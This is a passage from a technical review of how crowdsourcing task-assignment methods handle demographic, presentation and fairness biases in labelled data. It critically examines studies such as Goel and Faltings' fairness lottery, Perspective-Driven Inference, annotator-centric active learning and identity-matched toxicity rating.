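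- No worker's probability exceeds a limit, β.
- The false-positive rates for the two races differ by no more than a tolerance, α.
- The average price of a label stays within the budget.

The requester can add a condition on false-negative rates in the same way. Every condition constrains a weighted sum of the probabilities, with fixed weights, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly and quickly. The requester doesn't have to know the items in advance, because the same lottery applies to every item. Sometimes no policy meets all the conditions, and the requester has to relax one.

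A hypothetical example has three workers. Worker A is right 75% of the time but has a false-positive rate of 40% for Black defendants and 20% for White ones, a gap of +0.2. Worker B is right 70% of the time, with rates of 25% and 35%, a gap of −0.1. Worker C is right only 60% of the time but has no gap.

| Conditions | A's share | B's share | C's share | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
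| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | +0.20 | 0.750 |
| Gap of at most 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 0% | +0.05 | 0.725 |
| No gap | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0 | 0.717 |
| No gap, nobody above half | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0.688 |

In the third row, the false-positive rate is 30% for both races. For Black defendants, it is a third of A's 40% plus two-thirds of B's 25%, and for White defendants, a third of A's 20% plus two-thirds of B's 35%. The policy balances workers who are too harsh on one group against workers who are too harsh on the other, without making any of them less biased. It therefore needs both kinds of worker, and if everyone in the pool had A's bias, no lottery could remove the gap.

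The requester can also lose the balance later, when combining the labels. If the requester counted A's labels twice because A is more accurate, A's effective share would rise from a third to a half, and the gap would return to 0.05.

Hettiachchi and colleagues class Goel and Faltings's method as question assignment, but its lottery does not depend on the item and only sets each worker's share of the work. Goel and Faltings chose this design for cases where the requester does not know the sensitive attribute or is not allowed to use it. The requester still needs to know the attribute for the gold tasks that measure each worker's error rates.

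Ignoring race when assigning cases can reduce accuracy. Suppose half of the defendants are Black, half of each race reoffend, and A and B are equally good at spotting reoffenders of both races. Sending all White defendants to A and all Black defendants to B would give an accuracy of 0.763, higher than A achieves alone, with a gap of only 0.05. But courts might not accept using a defendant's race to choose who judges the case.

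Goel and Faltings use "diversity" to mean the limit β. In most of their tests β was 0.01, so at least 100 people had to share the work. This prevents two busy workers from supplying most of the labels. However, all of the workers could be young men, because β limits individuals and not groups.

### How much the guarantee promises

So far, the requester has known every worker's error rates. In practice, the requester has to estimate them from gold tasks of four types, one for each combination of race and true answer. The first theorem in the paper limits how unfair a policy can be when it looks fair on those estimates. With probability at least γ, the true gap is no more than α + δ, where:

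δ = 2 × √{[ln 2 − ln(1 − γ^(1/2n))] ÷ 2N}

Here n is the number of workers and N is the number of gold tasks of each type that each worker does. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. For any one false-positive rate, the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2Nε²). Each worker has one rate for each race, so there are 2n rates. The root of 2n comes from requiring all of them to be within ε of their true values at once. The leading 2 is there because the two races' rates can be wrong in opposite directions.

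Goel and Faltings' experiment had 400 workers and, in many of the tests, 20 gold tasks of each type. These numbers give a δ of about 1.02 at 95% confidence. No gap between two rates can exceed 1, so the theorem provides no guarantee at this size. Reducing δ to 0.05 would take about 8,300 gold tasks of each type per worker, or some 13 million answers in all. Even 20 of each type requires 32,000 answers, about five times the number of Black and White defendants in the Broward County dataset.

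The second theorem limits the accuracy lost by working from estimates:

loss ≤ 2nβ × √{[ln 2 − ln(1 − γ^(1/4n))] ÷ 2N}

With β at 0.01, the bound comes to 4.2, although accuracy can't exceed 1. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the factor nβ can be dropped, but this only tightens the bound to 1.05. The theorem also assumes that the policy chosen from the estimates is fair in reality, and that the best real policy looks fair on the estimates. Both assumptions may fail when the estimates are noisy and the tolerance is strict.

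The method can still work when the guarantee is empty, because the theorem allows for the worst case, in which every worker's estimate is wrong by the maximum amount in the same direction. Chance errors mostly cancel out across a large pool. If 100 workers shared the work equally and each had a true false-positive rate of about 40%, the error in the estimated gap would typically be about 1.5 percentage points.

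That figure assumes that the requester picked the workers without looking at their scores, but the program uses those scores to pick them. Suppose the average worker's true gap is ten points, and half of the variation in measured gaps is noise. Workers who measured zero on the gold tasks did so partly by luck, and their true gap averages about five points. A policy that relies on them will look fair on the gold tasks and then reproduce part of the crowd's bias.

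### The test on simulated answers

Goel and Faltings wanted to test their method on Dressel and Farid's data, but each defendant had predictions from only 20 of the 400 workers, so the lottery could pick a worker with no recorded prediction for that defendant. They estimated each worker's error rates from the real answers and used those rates to simulate every worker's prediction for all 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants. In some tests every worker charged $1 per label. In others, each charged either $1 or $3, and more accurate workers were more likely to charge $3.

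They compared their policy with a random choice of workers and with a greedy method that favours accuracy per dollar. With a tolerance of one percentage point on both kinds of error, the racial gaps shrank towards that limit as the number of gold tasks rose. When prices were equal, the policy was about as accurate as the greedy method. When prices varied, it was fairer and more accurate, although the greedy method had no explicit budget limit. Loosening the tolerance improved label accuracy, and tightening the limit on each worker's share reduced it.

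The simulation favours the method because the simulated workers behave exactly as the model assumes, with fixed error rates and independent mistakes, whereas the real workers seem to have shared many of their mistakes. Shared mistakes would affect the results if the requester combined several labels by voting, but they would not change the average accuracy of single labels.

The simulated workers' biases may also be exaggerated. Each real worker made 50 predictions, which leaves only about a dozen for each combination of race and outcome. If a worker's true false-positive rate were 40% for both races, the gap measured from 12 predictions per race would still have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In the simulation, these chance differences become lasting traits. The simulated crowd therefore probably contains more people with strong and opposite biases than the real one did, and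 the method depends on such people. Goel and Faltings consider 50 answers enough for good estimates, though they concede that the synthetic data is not ideal. In their survey, Hettiachchi and colleagues describe the evaluation as using real crowdsourcing data, but only the defendants and error rates were real, and the answers were simulated.

### What assignment can do about presentation

A worker's error rates also depend on how the task is presented. Lin and colleagues repeated Dressel and Farid's study and extended it to other data, with 645 participants making 32,250 predictions. They randomly assigned people to learn the outcome after each prediction, as in the original, or to get no feedback. Feedback made little difference on the original question, where 64% of answers were right with it and 62% without. On a second question, whether the defendant would be rearrested for a violent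 crime, accuracy was 83% with feedback and 60% without.

Only 11% of the defendants had been rearrested for violence. Participants without feedback overestimated the risk even though the instructions repeatedly stated the true rate. For the feedback group, Lin and colleagues counted only the last ten answers, to give people time to learn. Error rates measured in one version of a task may therefore be badly wrong for another, and a policy calculated from them may no longer be fair.

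The linear program could in principle allow for this by treating each worker as two, one with feedback and one without, and choosing among all the combinations. Goel and Faltings don't propose this, and it would double the number of gold answers in their experiment to 64,000.

Choosing which workers to assign changes each group's share of the labels, but it can't remove a shift that affects all workers equally. This is why correcting only the worker pool in the opening example left the news site's figure five points too high.

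Such a shift can have no effect on the fairness condition. Suppose a new wording makes A and B ten points more likely to predict reoffending for every defendant. If A does a third of the work and B does two-thirds, the false-positive rate rises from 30% to 40% for both races, so the gap is still zero. If half of the defendants reoffend, accuracy doesn't change either, much as in Duan and colleagues' experiments. The program would keep the same policy even though workers wrongly flagged many more people.

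Assignment can help if it also decides which version of the task each worker sees. The news site could randomly give half of its younger workers and half of its older workers a neutral question, and give everyone else the loaded one. With equal numbers of labels in each cell, and the same comments in both versions, it would expect these rates:

| | Neutral question | Loaded question |
|---|---|---|
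| Younger workers | 30% | 35% |
| Older workers | 50% | 55% |

Age accounts for the difference between the rows, and wording for the difference between the columns. Averaging the four cells gives 42.5%, so mixing the versions has halved the presentation bias. The site can remove the rest by using only the neutral column, if it can tell which version is neutral.

If the loaded question affected only younger workers, their row would show a larger difference and the older workers' row would show none. Detecting a five-point difference of this kind between the age groups would take the site about four times as many labels as detecting a five-point shift in everyone.

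Reusing such a measurement for another task is also risky. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the effect of feedback rose from 2 points to 23 when the question changed from any rearrest to rearrest for violence.

### When there is no true answer

Hettiachchi and colleagues cite Goel and Faltings when they suggest that task assignment might manage population and presentation bias. But Goel and Faltings address a different problem, the unequal treatment of the people described in the items. An assignment policy can give Black and White defendants equal error rates even if every worker is under 30. The policy also needs true answers, both to measure the workers' accuracy and to define an error.

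Those answers can also be biased. The Broward County data record whether the police arrested someone again, not whether the person committed another crime. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people, some of the apparent false positives among White defendants are correct predictions about people who reoffended but weren't caught.

Goel and Faltings leave open what fairness would mean for tasks such as judging offensiveness, because these tasks have no clear notion of an error. They also expect that workers might have an incentive to lie.

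The same mathematics could still deal with population bias directly. The requester would add a condition that the older workers' probabilities add up to older people's share of the target population. This is another simple sum, so the problem remains a linear program. The site must have enough older workers, though. If they must supply half of the labels and nobody may do more than 1% of the work, the site needs at least 50 of them.

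Continuing to maximise accuracy while matching workers to the readers' ages would be unwise, because the program would fill the places for older workers with those who agreed most with whoever set the gold tasks. The workers' views might then still differ from the readers'.

Without an accuracy score, the site could use the program to find the policy that spreads the work as evenly as possible within each age group. In a pool of 80 younger and 20 older workers, each older worker would do 2.5% of the labelling and each younger worker about 0.6%. Survey researchers would call this quota sampling with equal workloads, and the site could work it out without a linear program. This policy would avoid the loss of precision from weighting the labels afterwards, but the habits of 20 people would determine half of the data.

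## Tests of assignment methods on stored labels

Goel and Faltings had to simulate their workers' answers because too few workers had judged each defendant. When many workers have labelled the same items, researchers can use real answers in a replay test. They hide all the stored labels and reveal only those an assignment method selects, each specified by item and worker. Once the method reaches its label limit, they compare the result with the full set of labels and with the result from the same number of randomly chosen labels.

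Suppose 20 workers have each labelled the same 100 comments for the news site. The site could then test an assignment method by letting it reveal 300 of the 2,000 stored labels. The site could repeat the test hundreds of times without paying for new labels.

A replay that chooses between workers depends on knowing who gave each label. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) studied datasets in which three people rated the emotion in each line of a conversation. They had earlier reported that some workers' votes were much more informative than others', but withdrew the claim after finding that the three columns of votes in one dataset did not belong to three fixed people. In the part of the data where they could identify the same three workers throughout, knowing who cast each vote made no clear difference.

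### Extra labels where a model does worst

Mehrotra and colleagues designed Perspective-Driven Inference for requesters who can have a language model rate every text but can afford only a few human ratings. The method estimates an average rating for each group of workers and doesn't produce a label for each text. A requester could then weight the averages by each group's share of the target population.

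They tested it on 1,000 politeness ratings and 1,000 offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN. GPT-5.2 rated the texts in advance, and the method could reveal 200 of the human ratings for each task. It works as follows:

1. Reveal 100 ratings at random.
2. For each one, square the difference between the worker's rating and the model's.
3. Train a program to predict this squared error from the worker's demographic traits.
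4. Reveal another batch, favouring workers for whom the program predicts a large error.
5. Retrain the program and repeat until three batches have used up the budget.

The sampling rule in step 4 is:

chance of revealing a rating ∝ predicted squared error for a worker with those traits

The method also spreads a tenth of the probability evenly, so that every rating has some chance of selection. Afterwards it gives each revealed rating a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being revealed. A rating with a 40% chance counts 2.5 times and one with a 20% chance counts five times, which corrects for the uneven sampling. The estimate for each group is then:

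group average = λ × model's average on the hidden ratings + average of (worker's rating − λ × model's rating) on the revealed ones

Both averages are weighted, and λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. If λ is 1 and the model's average for older workers' texts is 2.0, the estimate is 2.4 when older workers rate the revealed texts 0.4 points higher than the model does.

The main comparison method used the same kind of correction but picked all 200 ratings at random. The table gives the average error over 20 trials, in percentage points.

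| Workers' age | Politeness, random | Politeness, targeted | Offensiveness, random | Offensiveness, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 2.93 | 5.51 | 2.38 | 7.31 |
| 35–49 | 2.49 | 4.58 | 3.57 | 5.57 |
| 50 and over | 13.63 | 11.23 | 5.64 | 5.24 |
| Average of the three | 6.35 | 7.10 | 3.86 | 6.04 |

Targeting reduced the error for the oldest group, which the model predicted worst, but increased it for the other two groups and on average. The oldest group supplied only a few more revealed ratings, an average of 12.2 instead of 9.2 on politeness and 25.8 instead of 21.6 on offensiveness. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so these increases should reduce it by about 13% and 8%, close to the observed reductions.

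The losses are harder to explain. On politeness, the two younger groups' combined number of ratings fell by only about three, from 191, yet their errors nearly doubled. Uneven weights are a likely cause, since they make an average less precise. The sampling rule may make this worse than necessary, because it gives a group with four times the expected squared error four times the chance of selection. According to sampling theory, random error is lowest when the chance is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, which would give that group only twice the chance.

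With only 20 trials, the gain is also less certain than the loss. If each trial's error follows a bell curve around zero, chance alone would typically move the politeness difference for the oldest group by about three points, more than the 2.4-point gain. The 4.9-point loss for the youngest group on offensiveness is nearly four times what chance would typically produce.

The reference values are uncertain too. Judging by the random draws, people aged 50 and over supplied only about 5% of the 1,000 politeness ratings and 11% of the offensiveness ratings, even though Pei and Jurgens recruited POPQUORN's workers to match the population on age. The reference average for older workers therefore comes from roughly 46 ratings in one task and 108 in the other.

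A simple quota, which Mehrotra and colleagues didn't test, might have worked better. Reserving 30 of the 200 politeness ratings for the oldest group should have reduced that group's random error by about 45% and raised the other groups' errors by about 6%. Unlike their method, a quota requires the requester to decide in advance which group needs more labels, but it can't take labels away from that group by mistake, whereas targeting reduced the average number of offensiveness ratings from Black workers from 9.0 to 6.8.

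The method can help only if the model's errors differ between groups, which may not be the case even when the groups' labels differ. Mehrotra and colleagues checked for this difference on three more datasets, using another model, gpt-oss-120b. One dataset contains tweets about Brexit, labelled for hate speech by three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people. One group applied the label to 21% of the sampled items and the other to 5%, but the model was wrong about equally often for both. Mehrotra and colleagues expected no gain on this dataset or on one about irony, so they didn't run the method on either.

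On the third dataset, in which people judged sarcasm, the results resembled those for POPQUORN. Black workers, for whom the model did worst, supplied 38% more of the revealed ratings than under random sampling. The model's error for them fell from 8.67 to 8.21 points, but its average error across four ethnic groups rose from 8.59 to 9.51.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe their method as an improvement for groups that models represent badly, not as a better method overall. The news site might use it to find out what older readers think, but random sampling would probably work better for a single figure covering all its readers. A group's squared error can be large because the model misjudges the group or because its members disagree with each other. The program can't distinguish these causes and requests more labels in both cases.

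### Choosing a worker for each item

Requesters who need training data have to decide which items to label as well as who should label them. Active learning addresses the first decision. A model trains on the labels collected so far, a program picks the items from which the model should learn most, people label them, and the cycle repeats. Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, added a step in which the program also picks one worker for each chosen item. They tried three rules besides random choice:

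- **Rarest label.** Find the label with the fewest uses so far and pick the available worker who has given it most often.
- **Unfamiliar item.** Pick the worker whose earlier items were least similar in meaning to this one.
- **Most different worker.** Describe each worker by the items they have labelled and the labels they gave, then pick the one least like the others available.

The rules draw on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a fair society does the best it can for its worst-off members. Here, the worst-off are the workers whose labels the model predicts least well.

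The researchers replayed labels from three datasets. The most informative was DICES, which has 990 chatbot conversations with an average of 73 safety labels each. The table shows the results when the program chose conversations at random. The last two columns give the distance between the model's predictions and the workers' labels, so lower is better.

| Whose labels the program revealed | Labels saved | Distance from all workers' labels | Distance for the worst-off tenth of workers |
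|---|---|---|---|
| A random worker's | 37% | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| Rarest label | 33% | 0.101 | 0.450 |
| Unfamiliar item | 36% | 0.103 | 0.447 |
| Most different worker | 30% | 0.142 | 0.370 |
| Every worker's, for the chosen conversations | 0.1% | 0.112 | 0.425 |
| Every worker's, for all conversations | 0% | 0.105 | 0.479 |

Random choice of workers saved the most labels, so the saving came from collecting one label at a time and stopping early, not from the rules. The rule that picked the most different worker was much better for the tenth of workers whom the model represented worst, but it was the worst at matching the workers as a whole. Perspective-Driven Inference showed the same trade-off. The unfamiliar-item rule predicted the majority label better than random choice did, with an F1 of 61 against 53, but both figures are averages of only three runs.

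Van der Meer and colleagues also measured the share of conversations that had about as much disagreement in the revealed data as in the full data. After 10,000 labels, the share was 33% for the rarest-label rule, 32% for the most-different rule, and 27% for random choice. Near the end of the test, random choice had reached 64% and the most-different rule had fallen to 17% because it had collected too much disagreement. The rarest-label and most-different rules can find minority views quickly, but a requester who keeps using them will overrepresent those views.

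None of the rules uses a target population. On the news site, 34% of the pool's labels are "offensive", so the rarest-label rule would select workers who often use that label and push the share towards 50%, with nothing to stop it at the readers' 40%. If the pool had been too old and had labelled 46% of comments offensive, the same rule would still push the share towards 50%, further from the target.

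The rules made much less difference on the other two datasets, which have only three or four labels per item. One of them has about 8,000 workers, but a replay can pick only from the three who labelled a given comment. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that their approach needs a large and varied pool for each item, especially when a task is highly subjective. They also note that a live requester could ask many more people, so the replay may understate what the rules can do.

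*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, also identifies a problem with how items are chosen. Active learning often selects the items about which the model is least certain, on the assumption that more labels will resolve the uncertainty. If people really do disagree about a comment, the model should stay uncertain, and collecting more labels for it may waste money. The review found that most studies treat disagreement either entirely as error or entirely as genuine difference, although both usually occur together. This matters for the rarest-label rule, because a careless worker who often presses the wrong button can look like someone with a minority view. The review also notes that researchers have yet to build and test many of the adaptations it discusses.

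### When the majority shares a bias

Methods that look for the most accurate worker need a way to tell who is right. In *Designing Closed-Loop Models for Task Allocation*, Keswani, Celis and colleagues (2023) consider a requester who has no gold tasks and must use the workers' majority vote. The assignment method gives more work to workers who agree with the vote, and their answers then influence later votes.

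In their model, this loop can preserve a bias. Suppose 70% of workers judge comments about group A correctly only half the time and comments about group B always correctly, while the other 30% are the reverse. Workers chosen at random will be right on 65% of the comments about A and 85% of those about B. Keswani and colleagues prove that training on the workers' own answers doesn't reduce this 20-point gap.

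Their solution is to start with a rough guess about which workers suit which items. A requester might assume, for example, that gay workers are better judges of attacks on gay people. Munir and colleagues cite some support for this kind of guess from research in which workers were significantly more likely to flag hate speech that targeted their own racial group. In the 70–30 example, if each biased worker is a fifth as likely to be chosen as each unbiased one under the guess, accuracy rises to about 84% for A and 96% for B, and the gap shrinks to 12 points.

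Keswani and colleagues tried two versions. Strict-Matching uses the guess only as a starting point. Smooth-Matching keeps using it but relies on it less as labels accumulate:

weight on the guess = T ÷ (number of items labelled so far + T)

If the requester sets T to 100, the guess has a weight of one half after 100 items and one tenth after 900.

In a simulation with three workers, each was always correct in one subject and correct 20% of the time in the other two. The initial guess gave the right expert a 70% chance of selection, which would produce 76% accuracy if the method learned nothing more. Strict-Matching reached 79% and Smooth-Matching reached 90%. Goel and Faltings's method reached only 50%, but Keswani and colleagues withheld the gold tasks it was designed to use.

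The next test reused stored labels on 25,500 online comments. About a third of the comments mentioned LGBTQ people, and another third mentioned Black people. Five LGBTQ workers, five Black workers and five other workers had labelled each comment. The methods had to identify attacks on a group. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless comment, so guessing would score 0.50.

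| Method | Correct answer set by separate workers | Correct answer set by the targeted group |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth-Matching | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Strict-Matching | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Best method without a starting guess | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The scores in the last column are higher partly because the methods could choose the same five workers from the targeted group whose majority vote was used as the correct answer. Even if all five had tossed coins, each would have agreed with the majority about 69% of the time. The middle column doesn't have this overlap, and the improvement there is only 0.02. However, its correct answers come from a general crowd, and the method was meant to improve on that crowd's judgement of attacks on minorities.

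### How many workers each item gets

Some methods set how many workers label each item without using information about who the workers are. Sameki, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *BUOCA*, assigned fewer workers to easy items and more to hard ones, and reported savings of up to 49 percentage points of the budget without loss of accuracy. Lai, Ishwar and Betke (2026), in *Budget-Optimized Crowdworker Allocation*, developed a way to calculate the best number of workers for each item from the items' difficulty alone. In a simulation where a machine-learning system stood in for the workers, their method did better than a leading commercial optimiser on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Such a test can't show whether the method affects groups of people differently.

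Assigning more workers to contested comments would help the news site hear from older people. With seven labels instead of three, the chance that no older worker has judged a comment falls from 51% to 21%. Keeping to the same budget might leave easy comments with one label each, raising that chance to 80%, but age should matter less for those comments. The larger panels would still be 80% younger workers on average, so the labels on contested comments would be more precise but have the same population bias.

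Varying the number of workers per item also helps only if the requester can predict which items need more. Wen and colleagues tested this on the emotion datasets by using workers' votes on one line of a conversation to predict their votes on the next. In all 15 comparisons, spreading the votes evenly gave better predictions than collecting three on some lines and none on others, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. A program that predicted how useful each extra vote would be did better than even spreading on two of the three datasets. It did worse on the third because its features carried almost no information about which lines needed more votes.

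The opposite strategy is to choose one good worker for each item. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025), for example, matches each item to a single worker to minimise the expected error, within the limits of what each worker can do. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared both strategies on real labels in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*. For each of three sets of 3,000 texts, they hired nine or ten people on Upwork to sort the texts into categories, such as types of news story. They then ran eight methods on the stored labels.

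No method was consistently best. Those that collected several workers' labels on the same text tended to do better than those that looked for the single best worker. One single-worker method was among the best on news stories and the worst on film plots. Collecting several labels per comment would also show the news site whether workers disagree. Totakura and colleagues measured only accuracy and recorded nothing about who the workers were, so their test provides little evidence about population bias.

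### Limits of a replay

In a replay, every worker is available immediately and always answers. A live requester who needs 500 more labels from older workers must find those workers and persuade them to take the job. Totakura and colleagues came closer to real conditions by letting workers skip texts, and workers skipped about 3% to 8% of them, but these workers had already accepted the job. The researchers also made up the workers' prices, setting higher prices for more accurate workers. In reality, workers from scarce groups may be the most expensive to recruit, whatever their accuracy.

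Workers might also answer differently if the method were live. People who learn that a requester chose them because they are over 60 may answer as they think older people should. If agreeing with the majority brings more work, as in the closed loop, workers have an incentive to guess what others will say, and the people who gave the stored labels didn't have that incentive.

Most replays also treat the full set of stored labels as the right answer. If the news site's lopsided pool had labelled every comment, a method that matched the full set perfectly would reproduce the pool's bias. A replay can measure population bias only if the stored labels come from a representative pool or the researcher gets the target from another source.

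The same problem applies to presentation bias. Each stored label records an answer to one version of the task, so choosing a different worker can't show what that worker would have said if the task had been presented differently. If everyone saw the loaded question, its effect is in both the revealed labels and the full set, so comparing them won't detect it. For 89 of the 3,000 news stories that Totakura and colleagues used, all ten workers chose a category other than the official one. Unclear categories or errors in the official answers could explain this, but no choice among those workers would have produced the official label.

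An assignment method can create a presentation effect that does not show up in a replay. The unfamiliar-item rule gives people texts unlike those they have already seen, which would change what they compare each text with. The replay, however, uses labels that people gave in the original sequence.

Researchers could test part of this with data from a randomised experiment by Kern and colleagues, who collected three labels on each tweet under each of five layouts. A program could choose which layout's labels to reveal as well as which worker's, though with only three workers per layout it would have little choice of workers. No one tried this in these replays.

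## Trials of assignment with live workers

Live trials include the recruitment, pay and worker reactions that replays leave out, but researchers have to pay for every label, and few have run such trials. Some trials set the mix of workers for a whole job, while others matched workers to the items they judged.

### Setting the mix for a whole job

In *Rehumanized Crowdsourcing* (2019), Barbosa and Chen proposed a framework that lets requesters decide how balanced or skewed their pool of workers should be. According to a workshop proposal by Hettiachchi and colleagues, a requester can set the mix by traits such as age and gender, and by the minimum wage in each worker's country. The task then goes to workers who fit the mix instead of whoever comes first.

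*A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (You, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports that its framework reduced demographic bias and raised workers' income. Neither result shows whether the labels changed. In their survey, Hettiachchi and colleagues credit the framework with better data quality. That is plausible when workers are the source of the data, but when they judge it, any improvement depends on whether the groups judge differently. Higher income also means a higher price per label, unless workers label faster.

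You and colleagues built on this idea in a three-month study of 75 workers on a South Korean government project in 2020. Six social enterprises recruited the workers, finding people an online platform might easily miss, such as elderly people, people with disabilities, women returning from a career break and North Korean defectors. The workers marked objects and actions in television clips, choosing from 1,763 categories.

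The project assigned the clips at random, so the study doesn't test routing. Random assignment makes it easier to compare groups, because no group got systematically harder clips. You and colleagues found that workers from different backgrounds tended to choose labels differently. They also found that people stayed engaged when other workers helped them and when they saw the software improve. They expect a model trained on such data to be less biased, but they infer this from who took part.

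However, the differences between groups may not come from the workers' backgrounds. Each enterprise trained its own workers and answered their questions in group chats. If older workers in one chat learned to label a scene in a certain way, the difference in their labels would look like an effect of age. The project also gave the enterprises 114 accounts for the 75 workers, so the activity on one account may not be the work of one person.

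### Three pools rating the same comments

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people judge comments about their own group differently. A recruitment company formed three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Hundreds of workers took part, and each pool gave five ratings to every one of the 25,500 news comments that Keswani and colleagues later reused in their replay.

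Workers had to answer at least 75% of 50 screening questions correctly to qualify, and the company kept the highest scorers. Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the screening to avoid teaching workers a correct answer to them. Even so, choosing people who share the requester's idea of toxicity may have made the three pools more alike.

The table shows the odds that each identity pool applied a label, relative to the control pool. A value of 1 means no difference.

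| Label | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the control pool called 20% of the comments toxic, an odds ratio of 1.04 would put the LGBTQ pool at just under 21%. Goyal and colleagues report that all the differences are statistically significant except the African American pool's on toxicity. But their regression had room for only three effects, so, like the POPQUORN regressions, it can't have given each worker a separate baseline. If each pool had 200 workers and personal leanings accounted for a tenth of the variation (both figures are invented), the true margins of error would be about eight times the published ones. The toxicity gap would then be well within the range expected by chance, and even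 the gaps on threats would be doubtful.

The averages also hide disagreements about individual comments, which went in both directions. On about 12% of the comments, an identity pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. A comment about fearing for gay relatives was rated toxic in four of the five control ratings and none of the LGBTQ ratings. Another, describing homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, was rated toxic in all five LGBTQ ratings and none of the control ratings.

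Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences, and averages of five ratings often differ by chance. If ratings of the same comment typically vary by 0.8 points, two pools of raters with identical views would differ by a point or more on 7% or 8% of comments. The researchers also point out that 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those with no difference. But two-thirds of all the comments were chosen for the dataset because they mentioned one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly above average.

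The researchers then trained a BERT model on each pool's ratings. The models' scores in the table are calculated as in Keswani and colleagues' replay, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Test set | Control | LGBTQ | African American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of hate speech test cases | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| News comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

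The LGBTQ pool's ratings produced the best model on two tests and the worst on the third, a set of news comments. A general crowd had labelled those comments, so the low score may partly reflect a different standard in the model's training data. The African American pool's ratings made the model worse on HateCheck. On a further test of whether models mistake harmless mentions of a group for abuse, that model did better than the control model on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". Belonging to one targeted group evidently doesn't make people better judges of comments about every other group. Goyal and colleagues give a single score for each model with no margin of error, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance in training.

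None of these models was trained on routed labels, because each pool rated every comment. Routing would use the LGBTQ pool's ratings for comments about gay people, the African American pool's ratings for comments about Black people, and the control pool's ratings for the rest. The researchers published all the ratings needed to train a model this way.

### Sending posts to the people they mention

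In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) matched workers to items. They hired 828 Americans through Prolific to rate posts about eight groups: women and Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ, Mexican and Muslim people. Each post was rated from 1 to 5 by three members of the group it described and three non-members. The 6,822 posts consisted of 2,520 machine-generated statements and 4,302 versions of those statements with an invented conversation added.

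Members and non-members, in separate panels of three, reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. A rough calculation based on agreement among the workers suggests that two panels from the same population would disagree almost as often, on about 27% of posts. That agreement averaged only about 0.36 across the eight groups, where 0 is chance.

The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a real difference. Non-members more often saw harm where members saw none, particularly in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that members saw. Similarly, among the comments with large differences in Goyal and colleagues' study, the control pool called 7.2% toxic and the African American pool 4.5%. Matching may therefore make a filter more lenient, even when the requester expects it to be stricter.

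The wording of the task may have contributed to the gap. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted, which members could judge from their own reaction but non-members had to guess. Some of the disagreement could come from wrong guesses, and might shrink if non-members were asked for their own opinion of the post.

Suvarna and colleagues trained two models on the members' ratings and tested them on 669 other posts, using members' ratings as the correct answers. One, based on Llama, beat OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5%. But o4-mini had not been trained on this dataset, so the gain combines the effect of members' ratings with the effect of training on similar posts. Comparing the model with a copy trained on non-members' ratings of the same posts would separate the two effects.

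Other requesters recruit only from the targeted group. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of online abuse against women in African and Levantine languages, recruited only women, with two workers and an expert for each language. This may well have been the right choice, but the women's labels alone can't show how much men's labels would have differed.

### Asking workers about their own experience

Recruiting people for their experience doesn't ensure that they use it. *Activating the Annotator* tested this with 104 workers on Prolific, who each rated ten posts from a set of 30 for harm, giving 1,040 labels. The posts, written for the study, dealt with immigration, religion or gender and were deliberately ambiguous. One defends wanting your hometown to stay recognisable.

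The experiment compared workers who had experience relevant to the posts, such as having migrated for posts on immigration, with an equal number who did not. Within each group, some workers only rated the posts and others were interviewed first. The interviewed workers read a short story about a local dispute and answered up to five questions from a language model about how their own lives related to it. The model turned their answers into a first-person account, which they could reread while rating the posts. The table gives the average harm rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

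| Workers | Plain task | After the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited for relevant experience | 2.88 | 3.16 |
| Recruited for having none | 2.68 | 3.08 |

Overall, the interview raised the average rating from 2.78 to 3.12 (p = 0.029). Recruitment made no significant difference to the ratings (p = 0.61), although workers with relevant experience found the posts more relevant to them. Recruitment may still have an effect. The two groups differed by about 0.13 points, and in a trial of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4.

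Agreement among the workers was already very low, at 0.11, and fell to 0.07 with the interview. It dropped almost to zero on the posts about religion and gender but rose slightly on immigration, which had the most workers. The researchers regard the overall fall as a success because they wanted a wider range of readings, though it would be a failure for a requester who wanted a single answer.

Workers also explained each rating, and the researchers analysed the explanations from 24 workers. The share of explanations that drew on the worker's own background rose from 10% in the plain task to 48% after the interview among workers without the relevant experience, and from 37% to 57% among those with it. Workers often drew on parts of their background that the recruitment questions hadn't covered. Some, for instance, judged the posts about gender in light of their class or the region where they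 grew up.

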